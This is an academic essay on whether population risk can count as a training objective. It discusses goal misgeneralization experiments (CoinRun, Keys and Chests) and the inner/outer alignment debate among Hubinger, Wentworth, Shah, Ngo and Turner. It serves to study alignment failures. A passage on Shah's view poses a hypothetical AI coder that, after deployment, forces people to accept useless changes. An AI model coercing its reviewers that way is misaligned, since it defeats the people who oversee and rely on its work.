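Höltgen and Williamson consider distributions a useful idealization for stable processes such as dice and random-number generators, but least suitable for predicting human behavior. In their view, deployment risk can be an ordinary average over the finite list of cases the model is used on, and someone could compute it afterwards. Performative prediction complicates this, because the list depends on which model the developer releases. If a bank chooses between two models, only the chosen model's cases will ever exist, so the other model's risk remains hypothetical even after every outcome is known.

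## Whether population risk can be the objective of a process that never computes it

Even if the training distribution $P$ exists, which Höltgen and Williamson doubt, a training program never computes an average over it. Aitchison nevertheless describes one-epoch training as optimizing the test loss. One might object that a process cannot have an objective it never computes. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what *objective* means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

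### Four meanings of "objective"

| Meaning | What the objective is | Who uses the word this way |
|---|---|---|
| Computed | The quantity whose gradient the program computes | Programmers, and textbooks that say optimization aims to reduce training error |
| Intended | What the designer wants training to achieve | Vapnik, and Holland and Tanabe, who name a low expected loss |
| Explanatory | The quantity whose fall best explains and predicts the result | Aitchison on one-epoch training, and Yao and colleagues, who compare a run with the path of the population gradient |
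| Corrective | The state to which the process returns after a disturbance | Control engineers, and philosophers who explain purpose by feedback |

The earlier model with a single number $w$ can have a different objective in each sense. Its loss on an example $z$ is $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, and its sample is 2, 4 and 9. Suppose the population has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. The computed objective is the loss on one of the three sample numbers at a time. The designer wants a low expected loss on new numbers, which is lowest at $w = 6$. Repeated passes with small steps take $w$ to about 5, the sample mean. If someone changes $w$ to 7 during the run, later steps bring it back to about 5, so the corrective objective is the empirical risk.

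Which risk explains the result depends on what one already knows. Someone who has seen the sample can predict the result from the empirical risk, and the population mean would add nothing. Before the sample is drawn, someone who knows only the population can predict that the result will be about 6, give or take 1.7. That prediction applies equally to a thousand runs on different samples, while the empirical risk on one sample predicts only the run on that sample.

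A trained model that plans may also have its own objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger stressed the difference between the loss function used in training and the objective a model learns to follow internally. An experiment with a video game shows how far the two can diverge.

### An agent that runs past the coin

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to earn a numerical reward, which works like a loss with the sign reversed. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin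 was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

The agents learned to finish these levels. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better obstacle avoidance, since the agent did not seek out the coin and moved right past it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

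In CoinRun, let $P$ be the distribution of levels with the coin at the end, and $Q$ the deployment distribution, with the coin anywhere. A policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the right-hand end earn the same reward on every level from $P$, so they have the same empirical risk and the same population risk on $P$. They differ only in their risk on $Q$. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data. For CoinRun, this is right only if "limited" refers to the kinds of level, because no number of additional levels from $P$ would distinguish the two policies.

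CoinRun is therefore no evidence that training fails to minimize population risk, since the agent may have done that very well. In the four senses, its objective comes out as follows:

- **Computed:** The training algorithm computes gradients of a substitute objective, which it builds from the rewards in recently played levels.
- **Intended:** The designers want the agent to reach the coin wherever it is.
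- **Explanatory:** Reaching the coin and moving right predict the course of training equally well, but only moving right predicts what the agent does when the coin is elsewhere.
- **Corrective:** If an agent began to stop short of the end, it would lose reward and later updates would correct this. But the coin and the end are in the same place, so the correction favors neither.

A small change to the training levels separates the two goals. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Across that training set, an agent like the one in *CoinRun*, which misses a randomly placed coin 41% of the time, would lose reward in only about 0.8% of levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to generalize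 to coins anywhere.

When two goals fit the training levels equally well, other features of the training determine which one the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. Brown and Young (2026) report in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that agents in a similar maze task mostly followed shape over color.

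Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The training reward did not determine these choices, but they were fairly consistent. They fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the rest. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. A simple simulation of the whole training history predicted the agents' choices well. The history of training may therefore best explain behavior outside $P$, and no single risk can summarize that history.

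### Does the objective include a distribution?

AI safety researchers often divide the problem of building a safe system into *outer alignment*, which means that the loss function matches what people want, and *inner alignment*, which means that the model's own objective matches the loss function. Which of these failed in CoinRun depends on what the training objective was, and researchers disagree about that.

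In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger calls an objective function outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" has safe aims. A footnote explains that such a model has the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, and Hubinger adds in the discussion under the post that this includes deployment. The CoinRun reward seems to pass this test, because an agent that is optimal on every level it meets will also go to coins in unusual places. The fault must then lie in how the agent generalized. In Hubinger's terms, this is an inner alignment failure only if the agent itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

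John Wentworth reaches the opposite conclusion in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He defines the objective as the expected reward over the training distribution, which is population risk with the sign reversed. If any system does well on this objective but badly in deployment, he argues, the objective was wrong, so CoinRun is an outer alignment failure. After some discussion, Wentworth concluded that the two sides were using different definitions, since Hubinger's notion of outer alignment excludes generalization errors. He still holds that a system can go wrong only through a bad objective, a failure to generalize, or incomplete optimization.

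Hubinger's "infinite data" does not always define a single optimum. If some model has the lowest possible loss at every point, that model is optimal whatever the proportions of the data. Otherwise the optimum depends on the proportions. In the earlier example with two groups and one prediction for everyone, the best prediction under squared loss was 0.05 when 5% of cases came from group B, and 0.5 when half did. The loss function is the same in both cases, so it does not determine an optimum until someone chooses a distribution.

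Participants in the discussion also objected that a model that only has to be optimal on finitely many data points could memorize the answers, and a memorizing model need not have safe aims. Hubinger replied that the requirement covers every input the model is ever given, so a model that only stored its training answers would fail as soon as it met a new case. He also conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then starts to break down as a concept. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* includes the complaint that reaching such an optimum might require data nobody can get.

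The best defense of Hubinger's definition is that it lets a designer evaluate a loss function without forecasting what training will produce. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) asks whether we would like a model that was trying to optimize the given loss, if we actually got one. If the reward is the number of paperclips made, we would not, and a designer can know this before training anything. But this test evaluates an intended objective and does not identify what drives the training process. When one commenter suggested treating the model as a subagent of gradient descent, someone, apparently Hubinger, replied that gradient descent is not an agent and is not really "trying" to do anything.

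### Rewards that nobody gave

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, thinks it is usually a mistake to classify failures as inner or outer. Suppose an AI system learns to write changes to a program, and people reward it whenever they accept a change. During training, they always judge the changes correctly. After deployment, the system forces people to accept useless changes. If the objective was to write changes that people would judge useful under normal conditions, the system learned the wrong goal. If the objective was to get changes accepted, the system achieved it, and the designers chose the wrong objective. The training data fit both descriptions equally well. To choose between them, one has to say what reward the designers would have given in situations that never came up. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* likewise notes that in some novel circumstances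 it is unclear what optimizing a given reward process would mean.

Shah accepts that CoinRun is a clear case, because a short program defines its reward and anyone can run that program on a level with a moved coin. A commenter on Shah's argument objected that even a known reward is irrelevant if it never occurred in training. The program would have given 10 points for the moved coin, but the agent never played such a level, so those points never entered an update. They therefore had no causal influence on the final model and cannot explain its behavior. Shah agreed that this was another good reason for skepticism. Still, a reward with no causal influence can be useful for judging an agent, since we can use it to classify running past the coin as a failure.

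Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) presents three framings of the distinction and a refinement of one of them. These lead to different accounts of CoinRun.

The simplest framing calls a failure inner if the agent acts competently in the new environment, earns little of the original reward and does something undesirable. Ngo warns that this works only if the original reward still has a clear meaning there. The refinement classifies failures by their cause. If the agent isn't trained further in the new environment, the cause must be the rewards it received during training and the way it generalized from them. This is close to the commenter's point. The CoinRun rewards were all correct, so Ngo's refinement would attribute the failure to the agent's *inductive biases*, meaning whatever makes it generalize one way and not another. But changing 2% of the levels largely fixed the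 problem without changing the reward function or the learning algorithm. The choice of training distribution therefore does not fit neatly under incorrect rewards or inductive biases.

Ngo defines a policy's goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with its estimates of how good those outcomes are. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the CoinRun agent does not represent the coin, reaching the coin is not one of its goals. But the definition does not settle what its goal is instead. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value a location. Ngo's definition refers to the value estimates, which come from the critic, but the actor determines what the agent does.

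The most speculative framing concerns systems that keep learning during deployment. Ngo attributes a failure to the designer's choice of rewards during deployment if a little feedback quickly changes the system's goals, and to earlier training if the goals resist a lot of feedback. The result with 2% random levels suggests that CoinRun agents might adapt to such feedback, although those agents saw random levels from the start and did not have to unlearn an established habit.

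### Loss as a chisel

Alex Turner rejects an assumption behind much of this debate, that a loss function represents a goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he compares the loss to a chisel that training uses to shape a network, and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is useful because of how it changes the dog's later behavior and need not encode what the trainer wants.

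In Turner's account, reward and loss supply a sequence of gradients on the empirical data, and each gradient changes how the network will generalize. He recommends using "loss" only for the physical computation or the mathematical function. Instead of describing a loss function as representing a human goal, he would ask which behavior and internal structures the updates produce. This is a version of the computed sense, though Turner would rather not speak of an objective at all. For CoinRun, this means asking which computations in the network the rewards strengthened. The agent moved right before every reward, so it is unsurprising that training strengthened that behavior.

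Describing individual updates can leave out regularities that appear only across many runs. Two runs with different random seeds make different updates, yet they often end with nearly the same error on new data. Unlike a list of gradients, the empirical and population risks help predict this. According to Turner, Shah calls the view of training as optimization toward high reward or low loss the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning, and calls the view of training as a series of updates the "quantum mechanics". The optimization view is easier to use but less accurate, and Shah advises people to remember where it fails. Turner complains that many researchers treat the more accurate view as an eccentric theory.

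The optimization view fails in CoinRun. It correctly predicts that the agent will earn a high reward on $P$, but not what the agent will do when the coin is moved. Turner's approach at least points to the right evidence, such as whether the network represents the coin. But it is not a general method for predicting how a network will generalize, which Turner calls the main unsolved problem.

### Does a process have to compute its objective?

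Turner's description fits SGD literally, because the program only computes losses on small batches. It changes the parameters after each batch, so even a full pass through the training data does not give the empirical risk of any one model. If a process cannot have an objective that it never computes, then the empirical risk is not the objective of SGD either. The only remaining candidates are the losses on individual batches, and a step that lowers one can raise another.

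Someone who accepts empirical risk but rejects population risk as the objective could answer that the program can compute the empirical risk from its stored sample. Random draws from that sample give unbiased gradients of the empirical risk by construction, while unbiased gradients of the population risk require fresh, independent draws from $P$, which depend on how someone collected the data. This difference is real, but the answer fails when a program trains for one pass and discards each example, because the program then cannot compute the empirical risk of its final model. In the benign underfitting example, the empirical risk even rises during such a run.

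Experiments on goal misgeneralization also show that a trained agent can pursue a quantity that no part of its training computed. In the Keys and Chests game, an agent earns rewards by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version with at most three reachable chests in the relevant test levels, so any keys beyond three are useless. The researchers measured how many keys the agents carried but never used this in training. The results suggest that the agents could still pursue keys effectively when they were doing badly at the real task of opening chests.

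The number of keys can therefore be the agent's behavioral objective even though nobody computed it during training. It could become the objective because keys and rewards went together in the training levels. For population risk to become an objective in the same way, it would need some connection to the data that training uses.

### Changing the population

One way to test for such a connection is to change the population and see whether the trained model changes. In the ID-number example, each label is 1 with probability 0.7. If ERM has to choose between a rule that always outputs 1 and a rule that always outputs 0, it chooses the first when 70 of the 100 labels in the sample are 1.

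If the probability of label 1 falls to 0.4 but the sample stays the same, ERM chooses the same rule as before, and that rule's population risk rises from 0.3 to 0.6. For any training procedure, once the data and the program's random choices are fixed, a change in $P$ cannot affect the result.

If we change the probability and also draw a new sample, the sample will contain about 40 ones. In about 97% of samples drawn this way, ERM chooses the rule that always outputs 0. So the population does affect training, but only through the sample.

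The commenter's argument about hypothetical rewards seems to apply to population risk too. A sample of 100 distinct IDs leaves out 999,900, which account for 99.99% of either rule's population risk, and the labels those IDs would have received had no influence on the choice of rule. However, a single probability governs the labels of all the IDs, seen and unseen, and it did influence the sample. In CoinRun, nothing in the training levels depended on the reward for a coin in an unusual place. The argument is therefore much stronger against the hypothetical reward than against population risk.

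Training also responds unevenly to changes in the population. If the probability changes for only one ID, a new sample of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that ID, so the change will almost certainly not affect training. This matters more when losses are large. If one kind of case has a probability of one in a million and a loss of one million, it adds 1 to the population risk, which may be more than all other cases together. But only about 1% of samples of 10,000 examples contain such a case. In the other 99%, training goes as it would if such cases did not exist. The gradient on a fresh example can therefore be right on average even though the largest part of the population risk has no effect on nearly every run.

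A thermostat also depends on room temperature indirectly, because it responds only to its sensor. If someone seals the sensor in a box at 20 degrees and then opens the windows, the room gets cold and the heating stays off. We still say that an ordinary thermostat controls the temperature of the room, because opening the windows normally lowers the reading and turns the heating on. If control required a response to the room while the sensor reading stayed fixed, no thermostat would control anything except its own sensor, so we should not apply that requirement to population risk either.

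An ordinary thermostat's sensor keeps receiving new information about the room, but many training runs make repeated passes over a fixed sample. Such a run is more like a thermostat whose sensor is in a closed cupboard warmed by the same heating system. The thermostat regulates the cupboard's temperature, and it regulates the room's only as long as the two stay close.

### Fresh data, old data and no data

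How far the comparison holds depends on how data are drawn from the population. The table again uses the model with a single number $w$. The original population mean is 6, and the sample of 2, 4 and 9 has a mean of 5.

| Data from the population | If the population mean rises to 8 during the run | If someone instead moves $w$ to 7 during the run |
|---|---|---|
| A new example at every step | $w$ moves towards 8 | $w$ moves towards 6 |
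| Only 2, 4 and 9, used repeatedly | No effect | $w$ returns to about 5 |
| The same three numbers, plus a large, regularly renewed held-out set that decides when to stop | No effect, because the run still ends at about 5 | $w$ moves towards 5 but stops near 6 |
| None | No effect | The population has no influence |

With new examples, the run keeps correcting itself towards the current population. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the new example, a run that was at 5 will on average have reached 7.9 by 30 steps after the change. Here the population risk is the corrective objective. It is also the natural explanatory one, since each example influences $w$ only briefly and the population determines where $w$ settles, apart from noise. This depends on the step size, though. If the steps shrink as $1/t$, so that $w$ is the average of all examples so far, later examples move $w$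 less and less, and the run becomes slow to correct either a disturbance or a change in the population.

When training makes repeated passes over a fixed sample, the population influences the run only through the drawing of that sample. Training then corrects the model towards the minimum of the empirical risk. If a network is large enough to fit every example, many different models reach this minimum. After a disturbance to such a network's parameters, further training may restore zero training loss at different parameters with a different population risk.

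A held-out set gives the population limited control over where the run stops. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and training moves it gradually towards 5. If the population mean falls to 4, the loss on new held-out examples begins to rise when $w$ passes 4, and the run stops there. If the mean rises to 8 instead, the held-out loss is still falling when $w$ reaches 5, but the training gradients cannot move $w$ any further.

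A deployment distribution that supplied no data can influence the run only through the designer. A hospital may choose its training scans because it expects to treat similar patients, and it would collect different scans if it expected different patients. Langosco and colleagues used their knowledge of the test distribution in the same way when they put coins in random places in 2% of the training levels. Without such knowledge, deployment risk can be the intended objective, but it cannot be the corrective one until feedback from deployment reaches the training program. It may still predict the result well if $P$ and $Q$ happen to be alike.

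### Feedback and missing goals

Philosophers have long debated whether this kind of feedback is enough for something to have a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, tries to explain purpose without appealing to minds or to causes in the future. It describes purposeful behavior as directed to a final condition in which the behaving thing stands in a definite relation to some object or event. Its model case is a torpedo that tracks a ship by negative feedback, comparing its course with signals from the ship and correcting the difference. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its movement does not lead to any particular final state, so in the terms used above it has an intended objective but no corrective one.

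Rosenblueth and colleagues require signals from the goal to guide the behavior at some time, though not necessarily throughout. They note that a frog may receive no further information about a fly once its strike has begun. A pass over fresh data is like a target-seeking torpedo because each example provides a noisy signal from the population, while repeated passes are like the frog's strike because they use information already collected. Training for an unknown deployment distribution has no such signals.

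Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for this account in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). First, a cat may wait for a mouse at a mousehole with no mouse inside, so its behavior cannot consist in a relation to an actual mouse. Second, one piece of behavior can bring an animal into a definite relation with more than one object, and the account does not determine which was the goal.

CoinRun illustrates the difficulty of several possible goals, because every successful run in the training levels ends at the coin, the wall and the right-hand edge all at once. Observing more such runs would not show which of these the agent was heading for. A defender of the feedback account can reply that a goal is whatever the behavior follows when the objects are apart, which moving the coin tests. Langosco and colleagues also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall, and their further experiments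 favored moving right. But such tests reveal the agent's goal without identifying a unique goal of the process that trained it. That process was equally compatible with all three goals, since they coincided in the training levels.

Doubts about whether a true distribution exists raise the same problem as the missing mouse. If there is no $P$, a training run cannot be related to the population risk, although it would go through the same steps. Scheffler suggested explaining learned behavior by its past effects. An infant who has learned to cry for its mother may do so because crying brought her before, even if she is away today. A similar explanation of training would refer only to the examples the program has already used. It would apply even if the population does not exist or has changed since the run, but population risk would play no part in explaining a single run.

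### Expected and actual offspring

In evolutionary biology, an expected value explains a process that never computes it. Natural selection works through actual births and deaths, but biologists explain the spread of a trait by its fitness. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), Susan Mills and John Beatty ask what fitness must be for these explanations to be informative. If fitness were just the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, "fitter organisms leave more offspring" would be true by definition.

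Mills and Beatty give the example of identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning while the other survives and has offspring. It seems wrong to say that the survivor was fitter, even though it left more offspring. They therefore define an organism's fitness, roughly, as its expected number of offspring in a given environment. This is a disposition, like the solubility of salt, and an organism can have it even if an accident prevents it from reproducing.

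Expected offspring relate to actual offspring much as population risk relates to empirical risk. Suppose each organism of type A has two offspring with probability 0.55 and otherwise none, while for type B the probability is 0.50. The expected numbers are 1.1 and 1.0. With ten organisms of each type, B leaves more offspring than A about a third of the time. With 10,000 of each, this almost never happens. Actual births determine the composition of the next generation, just as the sample determines a training run. But the difference in expected offspring explains why A usually spreads, and why it does so more reliably in large populations.

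If expected offspring can explain which types spread, population risk may likewise explain the results of training, even though no program computes it. The comparison works best for a single pass over fresh data, because each generation brings new births and deaths. Repeated passes would correspond to lightning striking the same types in every generation, and expected offspring would then soon become a poor guide to which type spreads.

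The comparison gives less support to calling population risk an "objective". Few biologists would say that evolution aims at expected offspring, even if they use it in every explanation. Someone who reserves the word "objective" for designers' purposes or for feedback can accept everything Mills and Beatty say and still deny that population risk is one. The remaining disagreement would be about terminology, since both sides would predict the same results from the same interventions.

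Fitness also depends on the environment, as Mills and Beatty's definition makes explicit. Wentworth uses this to explain human attitudes to contraception. Wanting birth control pills did not reduce anyone's number of offspring before pills existed, so selection could not remove the disposition, though it does reduce the number of offspring today. Ancestral fitness, rather than modern fitness, can help explain why people have such dispositions, because no births in the modern environment contributed to that earlier selection.
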